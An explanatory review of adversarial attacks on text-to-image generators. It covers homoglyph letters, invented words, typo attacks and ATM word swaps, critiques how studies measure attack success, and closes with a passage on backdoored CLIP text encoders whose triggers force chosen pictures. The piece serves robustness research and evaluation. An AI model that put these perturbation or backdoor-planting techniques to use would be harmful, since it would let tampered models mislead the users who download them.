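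Many of these attacks resemble ATM's additions because the endings tend to name the target. The prompt then has two subjects, and the generator draws one of them. Du and colleagues would expect the subject that forms faster to win, while Shahgir and colleagues would expect the one closer to the baseline. They could both be right if the denoiser more quickly forms the subjects it associates with a scene, but neither paper measures both formation speed and closeness to the baseline on the same pairs of subjects.

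## Is CLIP's text encoder the weak point?

An attacker can change Stable Diffusion's picture by disturbing CLIP's output alone, but nobody has shown that CLIP is the most fragile part of the generator. Repairing CLIP would fix some failures, such as those caused by a single foreign letter, but probably not others. In one test, the denoiser left out a mountain even though CLIP had encoded it separately and intact.

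Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, call the text encoder "the root cause" of the problems foreign letters cause. This could mean any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that attacking CLIP is enough to change the picture, that CLIP is more fragile than the denoiser, or that fixing CLIP would fix the generator.

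### What could make CLIP fragile

One cause is the tokeniser. When it breaks a less common word into pieces, the word loses some of its specific meaning, according to *The Market in the Model* (2026). If someone replaces the "o" in "mountain" with the Greek letter omicron, which looks the same but has a different Unicode number, the tokeniser produces several fragments instead of the token for "mountain". Nothing in CLIP's token table connects the rows for those fragments to the row for "mountain". CLIP could only have learned the connection from captions with the same odd spelling, and there were probably very few. Common misspellings appear in web captions, which may be why they usually do less harm than the ones an attacker searches for.

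CLIP also learned unintended associations from the captions. In mostly English data, a Greek letter is likely to appear near pictures of Greece. CLIP's training rewards any clue that helps match a caption with its picture, so CLIP can learn to associate the letter with Greek buildings.

CLIP also makes little use of word order. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP pictures with two captions that differed only in which object had which property. For a picture of a crouched cat beside an open door, the wrong caption described the cat as open and the door as crouched. CLIP chose the right caption in 62% of 28,748 cases, against 50% for guessing. When the captions swapped the two sides of a relation, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", CLIP scored 56% for spatial relations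 and 61% for verbs. BLIP, another model that matches images and text, scored 88% on the property test, so models of this kind can do the task.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the problem to the training task. They shuffled the words in captions and found that most models still matched the captions to the right pictures almost as well as before. A training batch of random image-caption pairs hardly ever contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so a model can do well by checking which words occur. Adding shuffled captions and very similar pictures to the batches made the models much better at the word-order tests.

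However, a model that neglects word order reacts too little to a change that matters, so one would not expect this weakness to make CLIP overreact to a stray character. It could still help an attacker who adds a noun, because CLIP may give the noun a lot of weight even where the grammar makes it incidental.

CLIP's text encoder also retains more than these matching tests suggest. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP on computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as an orange square and a blue triangle. CLIP did little better than chance at telling the right caption from one with the attributes swapped, with accuracies of 0.50 to 0.56 on three datasets. They then trained a linear classifier to identify one object's colour or other attribute from the caption's embedding alone. Its accuracy was 0.99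 to 1.00 on combinations not seen in training. As a control, they trained an encoder to register the attributes without linking them to objects, and a classifier on its text embeddings reached only 0.85.

So the text embedding does contain the information about which colour belongs to which object, but CLIP's comparison of text with images fails to use it. Stable Diffusion doesn't make that comparison. Its denoiser uses its own learned matrices to convert CLIP's vectors into keys and values, and these matrices could in principle extract the right pairing. The denoiser may therefore be partly the cause when Stable Diffusion paints the wrong object blue. However, the captions in this study were short and formulaic, and the pairing may be harder to decode from longer prompts.

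*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) suggests another possible cause. CLIP places text and image embeddings in largely separate regions, which may let a slight shift in a text's embedding change which image matches it. This could matter a great deal for image search, but it is less clear why it would affect a denoiser that never receives an image embedding.

### One foreign letter

Struppek and colleagues tested homoglyphs, characters from different scripts that look alike. They gave DALL-E 2 the prompt "A city in bright sunshine" and got cities in various styles. When they replaced the "A" with the Greek capital alpha, the cities had traditional Greek architecture, and two of the pictures resembled Athens. The Scandinavian "Å", which is easier to spot, produced cities beside the water.

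To measure the effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5, they inserted single letters into simple prompts such as "A small town". They then used a different CLIP model to compare the pictures with a prompt that names the culture, such as "A small Greek town". The "relative bias" is the percentage by which the letter increases the cosine similarity, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.25 is a bias of 25%. All five letters they tried had an effect. The Greek letter mainly changed buildings, and the Cyrillic letter had the weakest effect overall.

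These results alone don't tell us which part of the generator is responsible. Struppek and colleagues therefore examined CLIP's embeddings without generating any pictures. They borrowed a test from psychology that measures whether two sets of words differ in their associations. Let $A$ be a set of Greek letters and $B$ a set of Latin ones. For each word $w$, the test computes

$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b),$$

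which is positive if the word's embedding is closer to the Greek letters. With $X$ for words about Greek culture and $Y$ for words about Western culture in general, the effect size is

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y)}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over all the words}}.$$

It is 0 if the letters make no difference, and it can't exceed 2 if the two sets of words are the same size. Struppek and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's text encoder with a multilingual version of CLIP, which its developers trained on text in about a hundred languages:

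| Script | Stable Diffusion's CLIP | Multilingual CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.11 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | −0.46 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | −0.24 |
| Korean | 1.61 | −0.23 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.40 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. The African letters probably have a weaker effect because other languages, including Vietnamese, also use some of them. The comparison suggests that the associations come from the training data and aren't an inevitable result of CLIP's general method. But the test covered only the multilingual encoder's embeddings, so it doesn't show what a generator built on that encoder would draw.

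The most direct evidence is an experiment with no foreign letter in the prompt. Struppek and colleagues subtracted the embedding of a Latin letter from that of a Korean or Arabic one, then added the difference to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt. The pictures changed in much the same way as when the prompt contained the foreign letter, so a shift in CLIP's output is enough to produce the effect. Retraining the encoder to treat five look-alike letters as Latin ones also removed almost all of their effect, without any change to the denoiser.

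The denoiser also contributes, since it learned from its own training pictures what to draw when CLIP's vectors shift in a Greek direction. Struppek and colleagues call the interaction between the two components crucial. For this kind of failure, though, the encoder is clearly the place to intervene.

### Made-up words

Some made-up words produce specific pictures. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) joined parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for "birds" to make "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 generated pictures of birds from it. This is probably because CLIP's tokeniser splits the invented word into pieces that also occur in the real ones, and the encoder associates those pieces with birds.

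Shared tokens can't explain everything, because Millière also cut the words at places that don't match the tokeniser's boundaries, and the results, "Voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro", worked just as well. Other invented words contain no meaningful part of any word and only resemble a type of name. "Woldenbüchel", for example, produced views of a German or Austrian village. CLIP seems to have learned which kinds of spelling go with which kinds of picture, much as it learned about scripts.

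Some of the words also worked in DALL-E mini, which uses a different tokeniser and no diffusion. "Maripofarterling" produced butterflies in both models, while "farpapmaripterling" produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 and mushrooms in DALL-E mini. So sensitivity to made-up words is not unique to CLIP, though the response to a given word depends on the model. Millière shows sample pictures but gives no success rates, so it is hard to tell how reliable the method is.

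In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 200 nonsense words, generating 16 pictures for each. The words were built from letter groups that occur in English words with related meanings, such as "cr-" in "crash" and "crumble". Fraser matched each picture to the most similar one among all the others, then scored each word by the share of its pictures whose closest match came from the same word.

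| Kind of word | Number of words | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Built from English letter groups | 200 | 0.371 |
| Random but pronounceable | 100 | 0.209 |
| Unpronounceable consonants | 50 | 0.141 |
| Familiar, such as "mushroom" | 4 | 0.672 |

If the words had no influence on the pictures, the score would be about 0.003, since only 15 of the 5,663 other pictures come from the same word. Even strings of consonants therefore have a fairly consistent effect on the picture. The similarity measure also uses CLIP, which may make the groups look more distinct than they would to a person.

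Fraser attributes the higher score of the English-like words to the associations of their sounds, but fragments of ordinary words could explain much of it. Of the seven English-like words with perfect scores, Fraser excluded "crashor" and "groomus" because they contain the real words "crash" and "groom". Fraser counted three as genuine inventions, including "crashax", which produced images of off-road vehicles, and "broomix", which produced cartoon characters. These two contain "crash" and "broom", so the same rule should have excluded them.

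It is also debatable whether a response to a made-up word is a fault. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) note in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* that people associate invented words with meanings in fairly predictable ways. Somebody asked to draw "Woldenbüchel" might well draw a village. Guessing from spelling also helps a generator cope with typos and unfamiliar names. It becomes a weakness when the picture is specific and a human reader would have no idea what to expect.

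### DALL-E 2's "hidden vocabulary"

The most widely publicised made-up words came from DALL-E 2, which often draws gibberish when a prompt calls for written text. OpenAI's paper on the model, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), suggests that CLIP's embedding may not record spelling precisely. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked the model for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" and used the gibberish in the picture as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds.

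Daras and Dimakis proposed that DALL-E 2 had developed a hidden vocabulary of nonsense strings. They also conjectured that these strings are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, meaning that the vector for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" lies close to the vector for "bird". They couldn't check this because they could only submit prompts to the model.

Daras and Dimakis presented the work as a poster at a 2022 workshop and reported its limits. A longer phrase that they translated as "bugs" produced bugs or pests in only about half of the pictures. The bird phrase sometimes produced flying insects when they asked for a particular style. Many other strings produced unrelated pictures, and finding a reliable one took a lot of experimentation.

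Other researchers objected to the idea that these phrases form a vocabulary. According to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand*, Benjamin Hilton added "3D render" to the phrase for bugs and got sea creatures and rocks. His best guess was that the apparent meanings were due to chance, or possibly that the bird phrase looks like a Latin species name. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* adds that people had picked the published pictures from a larger set, and that the words didn't reliably combine the way words in a language should.

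Millière's explanation for the bird phrase is more specific. The phrase shares its initial tokens with "Apodidae" and "Ploceidae", the Latin names of two bird families. This is compatible with Daras and Dimakis's conjecture, because shared tokens could place the phrase's vector near "bird". The objections weaken the claim that DALL-E 2 has words with stable meanings more than they weaken this conjecture.

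The method also makes it easy to find a meaning after the fact. The farmers were supposed to be discussing vegetables, and when one of the strings produced birds, Daras and Dimakis suggested that birds might be interfering with the crop. Almost any recognisable picture could count as a translation this way. This is the weakest of the three demonstrations as evidence against CLIP, because it includes only one or two striking phrases, no measurement of the encoder, and no count of how many strings failed.

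### A mountain that CLIP encoded correctly

The best argument for blaming the denoiser comes from a test in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*. The paper's attack, ATM, had replaced "peak" with "peafowl" in a long prompt about a mountain, and the mountain disappeared from the image. This may be because the encoder mixed the two subjects in the end marker and the padding, which summarise the whole prompt.

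Du and colleagues encoded a short prompt about a mountain and another about a peafowl separately, so that the peafowl could not affect the mountain's vectors, including the summary at the end of its prompt. They then joined the two sets of vectors and gave them to the denoiser. The picture still showed almost no trace of a mountain. If the mountain's vectors were enough to produce a mountain on their own, it must have been lost in the denoiser.

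This test covered only one pair of subjects, and it gave the denoiser two complete encodings, or 154 vectors, when its training had always used 77. Results from many pairs would be more convincing, as would a check that the denoiser can handle joined prompts at all. The result does agree with the prompt-switching experiment by Du and colleagues, in which a salmon and a feather merged inside the denoiser.

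The denoiser sometimes keeps both subjects. Matsuhira and colleagues averaged the embeddings of pairs of randomly chosen nouns and generated ten pictures from each average with Stable Diffusion 1.4. For 62% of the 116 pairs, a CLIP-based detector found both concepts in at least two of the ten pictures. Sometimes the two appeared as separate objects, such as a calf in a cave, and sometimes they merged, as in an armoured spider. Averaging two embeddings is different from joining them, so these results don't contradict the one for the mountain, but they suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the choice of subjects.

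CLIP's text encoder may also be only part of the reason that images omit objects when an ordinary prompt names several. *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (2024) attributes the missing objects to the denoiser, where the attention for different words falls on the same part of the picture, but acknowledges that CLIP's poor handling of complex text may have a significant effect too.

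Others have found faults inside the encoder. *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024) examined prompts with two coloured objects and found that, in CLIP's last layer, "car" attended heavily to "green" when the car was supposed to be red. Such misplaced attention was less common in T5. *TIE* (2026) uses two signals from CLIP's text encoder. One indicates how likely a concept is to go missing, and the other indicates how strongly an attribute is tied to its object. Such signals can help predict a failure without causing it, since a concept that CLIP represents weakly may also be hard for the denoiser to draw.

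*Diffusion Lens* (2024) gets closer to the cause by giving the denoiser the output of the encoder's intermediate layers. With the prompt "A green cat and a blue rocket", pictures from some of these layers showed a correct green cat and others a correct blue rocket, but the final layer's picture didn't show both. In many other failures, an earlier layer had given a correct picture. The denoiser was the same each time, so in those cases the encoder's later layers must have made the vectors worse for generating the picture. In the remaining failures, no layer gave a correct picture, and the method can't show which component was responsible.

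### Attacks on CLIP, on the diffusion process, and on both

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, tried to separate the two components by attacking them in different ways. They restricted the attacker to errors that people might plausibly make. For the prompt "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky", their examples include the typo "rde", the look-alike spelling "rêd" and the sound-alike "read". (Another of their changes, from "sky" to "SKY", has no effect on Stable Diffusion, because CLIP's tokeniser converts everything to lower case.)

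The program first deletes each word in turn and generates pictures to find out which words matter most. It then takes the most important word, tries five random errors in it, keeps the one that changes the pictures most, and moves on to the next word. One of the two best versions measures the change with a t-test, which compares the CLIP scores of the new pictures with those of the original ones, relative to how much the scores vary. It gave these results on 100 prompts written by ChatGPT, with CLIP scores multiplied by 100:

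| Kind of error | Average character edits | CLIP score | Success according to raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.6 | – |
| Typos | 2.9 | 23.2 | 84% |
| Look-alike characters | 2.3 | 23.1 | 85% |
| Sound-alikes | 5.4 | 22.7 | 86% |

Attacks using look-alike characters needed the fewest edits. Gao and colleagues suggest that these characters completely disrupt the word's original embedding, which fits the token-based explanation. The errors look ordinary, but searching for effective ones matters, because many of the prompts still gave correct pictures when Gao and colleagues altered the important words by hand.

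To find out which component was at fault, they compared these attacks with two others. One targets CLIP alone by making the altered prompt's embedding as different as possible from the original's. The other is meant to target only the diffusion process. With $T$ for CLIP's text embedding, $\bar I$ for the average embedding of the generated pictures, and $x$ and $x'$ for the original and altered prompts, it maximises

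$$\left(\alpha\, T(x') - \beta\, \bar I\right)\cdot T(x),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between two aims. The first term keeps the two prompts similar by CLIP's measure, and the second makes the pictures match the original prompt less well.

Gao and colleagues altered between 0% and 80% of the words. For each attack, they plotted the pictures' average CLIP score against the average similarity of the two prompts, and fitted a line. A steeper line means the pictures get worse by a larger amount for the same change in text similarity.

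The paper contradicts itself about the slopes. One sentence gives the steepest line to the attack on CLIP alone and the shallowest to the attack on the diffusion process. The next gives the reverse for typos, with a slope of 0.21 for CLIP and 0.46 for the diffusion process. The paper also puts the largest difference between the two attacks at 0.15, although these two slopes differ by 0.25. The slopes appear only on a plot, and the tables cover other experiments, so the tables can't show which order is correct. The first sentence is probably the mistake, because slopes of 0.21 and 0.46 fit the paper's conclusion that attacking the diffusion process hurts the pictures more at a given text similarity.

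If so, a 10-point fall in text similarity corresponds to a 4.6-point fall in the CLIP score when the attack targets the diffusion process, and a 2.1-point fall when it targets CLIP. This difference in slope partly reflects the searches' different objectives, which made such a result likely from the start. The formula rewards prompts that damage the picture while text similarity stays high, whereas the attack on CLIP rewards low text similarity whatever happens to the picture.

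A deeper problem with attacking only the diffusion process is that the attacker can change nothing but the prompt, which reaches the denoiser only through CLIP. Gao and colleagues treat the encoder as unharmed if the pooled embedding hardly changes, but Stable Diffusion uses all 77 vectors, and some of those may have changed a lot. A steep slope could mean that the denoiser is too sensitive to small changes in these vectors, or that the pooled embedding doesn't reflect large ones, so the study doesn't establish how much each component is at fault.

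### Would a better encoder be enough?

The claim that attacking CLIP is enough has the best support of the three, and it follows partly from the design. The denoiser gets all its information about the prompt from CLIP, so a large enough change in CLIP's vectors will affect the picture. The experiments show that a very small change to the text can be enough. Struppek and colleagues needed only one letter, and the query-free attack needed at most five characters, although neither attack works on every prompt.

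We don't yet know whether CLIP is the most fragile part, because these studies don't measure CLIP and the denoiser on a common scale. One test could measure how far a one-letter edit moves CLIP's 77 output vectors, then move the vectors of an unaltered prompt equally far in random directions. If the random shifts also spoiled the picture, the denoiser would be too sensitive in general. If they did no harm, the problem would be the particular direction in which CLIP moved the vectors.

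Fixing CLIP would fix only some of the generator's failures. Retraining the encoder was enough to fix those caused by look-alike letters. It could plausibly also fix those caused by typos and other altered characters, since an encoder could learn to give a misspelt "mountain" nearly the same vectors as the correct word. Whether it would fix mixed-up colours is less certain, because CLIP's later layers seem to cause some of these errors, but its embeddings often still contain the correct colour information.

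If a prompt names a mountain and a peafowl, even an ideal encoder would represent both, because the prompt contains no error to correct. The denoiser would still have to draw both subjects.

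## How far can the reported success rates be trusted?

The success rates for attacks that alter characters are the best supported. Gao and colleagues asked three people to compare pictures from clean and altered prompts. By their ratings, typos, look-alike letters and sound-alikes spoiled the picture for 70% to 86% of prompts. The rates for attacks that alter words are less certain. ATM used the same classifier to guide its search and to count successes, and many of its altered prompts describe a different picture from the original. A later study found that ATM's edits to long prompts slightly raised the CLIP score.

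### When CLIP judges an attack on CLIP

Most of these studies attack a generator that uses CLIP's text encoder, then use CLIP again to decide whether the picture is wrong. How much this affects the reliability of the reported success rates depends on which text CLIP compares with the picture and on what the attacker optimised.

The query-free attack by Zhuang and colleagues searches, without using any pictures, for an altered prompt that is less similar to the clean one. If CLIP then compares the finished picture with the clean prompt, the edit can affect the score only by changing the picture. Suppose an altered prompt still produces a perfect bicycle, and CLIP scores this picture 0.30 against the clean prompt and 0.15 against the altered one. The 0.30 correctly indicates that the attack failed. The 0.15 would look like a success, although only the text has changed.

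Gao and colleagues and *Robustness in Both Domains* both score pictures against the clean prompt. They score with a different CLIP model from the one under attack, which reduces the risk that a result depends on the quirks of one model. Gao and colleagues searched with ViT-L/14 and scored with a closely related model that takes larger pictures. *Robustness in Both Domains* used the smaller ViT-B/16 to score pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

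Different CLIP models can still share weaknesses, but these don't always raise the reported success rate. For example, CLIP often fails to detect that two objects have swapped colours, so it would miss some successful attacks that cause such swaps.

The problem is more serious in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, because ATM's search uses gradients from the same CLIP classifier that later counts the successes, so it can find pictures that this classifier gets wrong but a person would get right. ATM can change the picture only through the prompt, which makes it much less able to exploit the classifier than an attacker who can adjust single pixels. But keeping only the successes among 100 candidate prompts per class favours prompts whose pictures the classifier gets wrong.

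Du and colleagues calculate the success rate by dividing the number of successful attacks by the 1,000 classes. This definition doesn't specify whether one successful candidate out of 100 is enough for a class to count as a success. If it is, a classifier that independently misjudged only 2% of correct pictures would produce at least one false success in 87% of classes. Random edits succeeded for only 41.4% of long prompts, so false successes were probably less common than in this example, provided the random edits went through the same selection.

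Du and colleagues don't report how often the classifier rejects pictures from unaltered prompts, though that figure would help. It is unlikely to be zero, since *Robustness in Both Domains* reports that CLIP ViT-L/14 names the right class for only 76.4% of real ImageNet photographs.

Two of the measures in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, FID and the Inception Score, don't depend on CLIP. The Inception Score uses another image classifier and is high when each picture clearly belongs to one class and the whole set covers many classes.

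| Prompts | Edits | Success according to CLIP | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | None | – | 18.51 | 101.3 |
| Short | Random | 79.2% | 29.21 | 66.7 |
| Short | ATM | 91.1% | 30.09 | 66.0 |
| Long | None | – | 17.95 | 103.6 |
| Long | Random | 41.4% | 24.16 | 91.3 |
| Long | ATM | 81.2% | 29.65 | 66.1 |

On long prompts, ATM does far more damage than random edits by all three measures. On short prompts, it leads by 12 percentage points when success is measured with CLIP, but is barely ahead on the other two measures. The lead may still be real, because those two measures don't check whether a picture matches its prompt. A clear picture of the wrong animal could score well on both.

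### What human raters add

Gao and colleagues' raters scored how well the clean and the altered prompt's pictures matched the original text. An attack succeeded if the score fell by more than one point. The study used two search objectives. One is the t-test on CLIP scores described earlier, and the other, MMD (maximum mean discrepancy), compares the new pictures with the old ones without using the text. These are some of the results, with CLIP scores multiplied by 100:

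| Prompts | Errors | Objective | Fall in CLIP score | Success according to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT | Typos | t-test | 4.4 | 84% |
| Written by ChatGPT | Typos | MMD | 3.1 | 84% |
| Written by ChatGPT | Sound-alikes | t-test | 4.9 | 86% |
| Written by ChatGPT | Sound-alikes | MMD | 1.5 | 80% |
| Written by users | Typos | t-test | 6.5 | 77% |
| Written by users | Sound-alikes | MMD | 2.5 | 70% |

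The ratings confirm that the attacks work, but the raters' success rates don't closely match the falls in CLIP score. With sound-alikes in ChatGPT's prompts, the CLIP score fell by 1.5 points under MMD, less than a third of its fall under the t-test, but the raters' success rate was only six percentage points lower than under the t-test. The largest fall in CLIP score in the table came with one of the lowest success rates. The average CLIP score can therefore change little even when an attack spoils many pictures.

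The success rates based on human ratings may be somewhat too high, because Gao and colleagues left out prompts for which the altered version produced a clearly better picture. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, 75 get worse, 10 get better and 15 stay about the same. Their formula gives 75/90, or 83%, instead of 75%. They also report only CLIP scores for random edits, so we can't compare human ratings of those edits with human ratings of the attacks. Changing the starting noise alone would probably have lowered the ratings of some pictures.

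Shahgir and colleagues also used human raters, but only to check their automatic judge, InstructBLIP.

### Does the altered prompt still ask for the same picture?

When ATM replaces "peak" with "peafowl" in a prompt about a mountain, the generator is right to draw a bird, because the prompt now includes one. Leaving out the mountain may still be a mistake, since the rest of the prompt still describes it.

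Many of Du and colleagues' other examples have this problem. ATM changes "a wild pig species" to "a wild rhino species" in a description of a warthog, and turns "conch snails" into "conch sharks". Both edits keep the subject's name, as ATM's rules require, but change what kind of thing the subject is.

Attacks that add words to a prompt can also inflate the success rate. One altered prompt asks for "an American black bear and a panda". The classifier must choose one of 1,000 class names for each picture, so the attack counts as a success if the panda scores higher, even when the generator has correctly drawn both animals. A sea lion with a spaniel raises the same problem. A fairer test would check whether the original subject is missing from the picture.

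Researchers who attack text classifiers faced this question earlier. Hou and colleagues asked four annotators whether 100 sentences from film reviews, altered by word-level attacks, were positive or negative. The annotators' answers matched the original label for 43.5% of the sentences. *Robustness in Both Domains* cites the other 56.5% as the share of attacks that changed the meaning of the sentence, but the study measured only whether the annotators' answers matched the original label.

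This test can miss changes in meaning, because a review that switches from praising the acting to praising the music is still positive. It can also overcount them, because people may disagree about the sentiment of some unaltered reviews. Still, guessing would match the original label half the time, so the altered sentences had largely lost their original sentiment, even though Hou and colleagues allowed changes to at most a quarter of the words and filtered out antonyms.

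*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) asked people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether an edit preserved the meaning. Edits from two word-swapping attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, both below the paper's proposed minimum of 4.

Image prompts are probably even more sensitive to word swaps. An odd synonym can leave a film review's sentiment intact, but an image generator may draw the synonym's other meaning. Gao and colleagues tried two existing word-level attacks on image prompts, which changed "a wooden chair" to "a wooden camera" and "a white cat" to "a green cat", so they decided against word-level attacks.

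Character edits are easier to defend as harmless to the meaning, and *Character-Level Robustness Should Be Revisited* also takes this view. But changing a single letter can turn one word into another, such as "bear" into "beer". Chanakya, Harsha and Singh (2024), in *Robustness of Generative Adversarial CLIPs Against Single-Character Adversarial Attacks*, therefore introduced the rule that an edit may not create a new English word. They studied GANs, an older kind of image generator that also uses text encoders, but the rule applies equally well to Stable Diffusion. *Robustness in Both Domains* adopted it for its tests of image generators.

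The rule is easy to automate, but it only approximates what a reader would understand. It excludes one of Gao and colleagues' sound-alikes, "a read ball" for "a red ball", which many people would still understand from context. It would also exclude most of ATM's edits. But it permits foreign words, such as the Spanish "pollo" for a chicken, and strings that nobody can read, so it also needs a limit on the number of edits.

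*Robustness in Both Domains* reports that other researchers either allow only replacements from neighbouring keys, or keep the first and last letters of each word unchanged and forbid special characters. Xia and colleagues' "bic)cle" would break the ban on special characters, but "bicucle" would satisfy all of these rules.

CLIP's text similarity can't replace such checks. When an attack is designed to make CLIP misread a text, we can't use CLIP's own output to judge whether the meaning has changed. For example, a person can still read "bic)cle" even if CLIP's embedding for it lies far from the original. Papers also interpret the measure in opposite ways. Du and colleagues treat a high value as good because it shows that an altered prompt stays close to the original, while Xia and colleagues treat a low value as good because they use it as a sign of damage.

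### The conflict over ATM on long prompts

Du and colleagues report that ATM succeeded on 81.2% of long prompts. When Xia and colleagues compared ATM with their own attack, they found that ATM raised the average CLIP score of long prompts from 0.318 to 0.331, meaning that, by this measure, the pictures matched the prompts slightly better after the attack.

The two results use different measures, but both studies also report FID and text similarity:

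| | Du and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts, FID without attack | 18.51 | 18.510 |
| Short prompts, FID with ATM | 30.09 | 30.092 |
| Short prompts, text similarity with ATM | 0.72 | 0.522 |
| Long prompts, FID without attack | 17.95 | 17.950 |
| Long prompts, FID with ATM | 29.65 | 16.337 |
| Long prompts, text similarity with ATM | 0.84 | 0.781 |

Part of the conflict could arise because success rates and CLIP scores measure different things. ATM's success rate depends only on which class name ranks first. The CLIP score compares the picture with the whole prompt, and a picture of a rhino on the savanna still matches most of a long description of a warthog. This could explain a small fall in the score, but it explains a rise less well.

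Xia and colleagues also don't say whether they compared the pictures with the clean prompt or the altered one. If they used the altered prompt, ATM's score of 0.331 would mean only that the generator followed the new text. That would remove much of the conflict, since a generator can follow the new text and still fail to show the original subject. It would also weaken Xia and colleagues' evidence for their own attack, because a scrambled prompt could get a low CLIP score whatever the picture showed.

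But neither explanation accounts for the FID values, because FID is calculated without using the prompts. FID on long prompts rose by almost 12 points in one study and fell by 1.6 in the other. Unless one of these values is wrong, the two studies must have evaluated different images for ATM on long prompts.

Different settings may explain the discrepancy. ATM's strength depends on how long it searches and how heavily it weights fluency and similarity. A weaker version would probably keep the altered prompts closer to the originals, but Xia and colleagues report lower text similarity. The two studies may have calculated text similarity differently, though, since their values for it also differ on short prompts, where their FID values match.

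Prompt selection could also affect the reported success rates. Du and colleagues keep the successful prompts from 100 candidates. If Xia and colleagues took one prompt per class without checking whether it worked, their average would include many failures.

The replication may also have failed in some other way. ATM can replace words throughout a prompt, while the query-free attack adds only five characters, yet Xia and colleagues report surprisingly similar results for the two on long prompts. The FID is 16.3 for ATM and between 15.8 and 16.6 for the query-free versions.

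Finally, the table may contain an error. The three other FID values above agree to two decimal places, so the studies probably share some results or pictures. Du and colleagues report 29.65 for ATM on long prompts. Xia and colleagues' table has 29.651, but in the row for a different attack on short prompts. This may be a coincidence, or the value may be in the wrong row.

We can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right. The FID values make it likely that the studies tested different prompts or that the table contains a mistake, so Xia and colleagues' result doesn't refute the 81.2%. Still, theirs is the only independent check of that figure, and it failed to confirm it. Running both measures on the same prompts and pictures would quickly show where the difference comes from.

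### What a sound test needs

A sound test would generate a picture from each clean prompt and another from its altered version, using the same starting noise for both, and repeat this with several noise samples. The researcher could then count how often the clean picture is right and the altered one is wrong. One pair of pictures per prompt isn't enough, because unlucky noise can spoil a picture without any attack. The test should also leave out prompts that the generator often gets wrong before the attack.

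When an attack is compared with random edits, both should make the same number of changes and go through the same selection. If the attacker keeps the best of 100 candidates, the comparison should use the best of 100 random edits. Otherwise, the attack's measured advantage includes the benefit of having more tries.

Testing more prompts makes smaller differences detectable. With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error (at 95% confidence) for a success rate of 81.2% is about 2.4 percentage points. For a rate of 84% on 100 prompts, it is about 7 points, which is too large to distinguish most of Gao and colleagues' variants from one another. RIATIG succeeded ten times out of ten on DALL-E 2, but an attack with a true success rate of 75% would do the same about 6% of the time.

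The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded should play no part in the search for altered prompts, and preferably shouldn't be a CLIP model. A model that answers questions about pictures can judge thousands of them, and human raters can check a random sample. The raters shouldn't know which pictures came from altered prompts.

Other people, who haven't seen the pictures, should judge whether the two prompts mean the same thing. Researchers can then report separate success rates for edits that preserve the meaning and edits that change it. Gao and colleagues come closest to this standard. They used human raters, 100 prompts from each of four sources and a random baseline, but they assumed that small edits would preserve the meaning and didn't ask anyone to confirm it.

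## What can happen if the text encoder itself has been tampered with?

An attacker who alters a text encoder's weights can make the generator draw a picture of their choice when a prompt contains a character they have chosen. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor and the character its trigger. In the best-known experiment, the altered encoder lost only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs, so users would be unlikely to notice. The best detector can tell prompts with a trigger from clean ones with 98% accuracy in tests. If the encoder is supposed to be an exact copy of a public one, comparing its weights with the original is simpler and more reliable.

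### Why a downloaded encoder is a risk

Few people train their own text encoder. According to *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the three most popular text encoders on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had 114,700, 64,000 and 18,200 downloads. These figures show how widely people share encoders, but they aren't evidence that any of the three has a backdoor. In the experiments below, the researchers planted all the backdoors themselves.

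*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) describes how an attacker could download a clean encoder, add a backdoor, and share the altered version under a web address similar to the original's. The attacker doesn't need to know which generator the victim uses, because the altered encoder can replace the original in any generator that uses it. Further training might weaken the backdoor, but most applications don't train the encoder further.

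An attacker who alters a prompt has to find a weakness that CLIP already has. For example, a Greek letter steers an unaltered model towards Greek buildings, and the attacker can't make it produce a teapot instead. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses both the trigger and the result, but the victim has to install the altered file, and the trigger has to get into a prompt. The victim might copy a prompt containing the trigger from a website, or use a tool that adds it when rewriting prompts. The trigger can also be an ordinary word that users type themselves.

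### One character, one chosen picture

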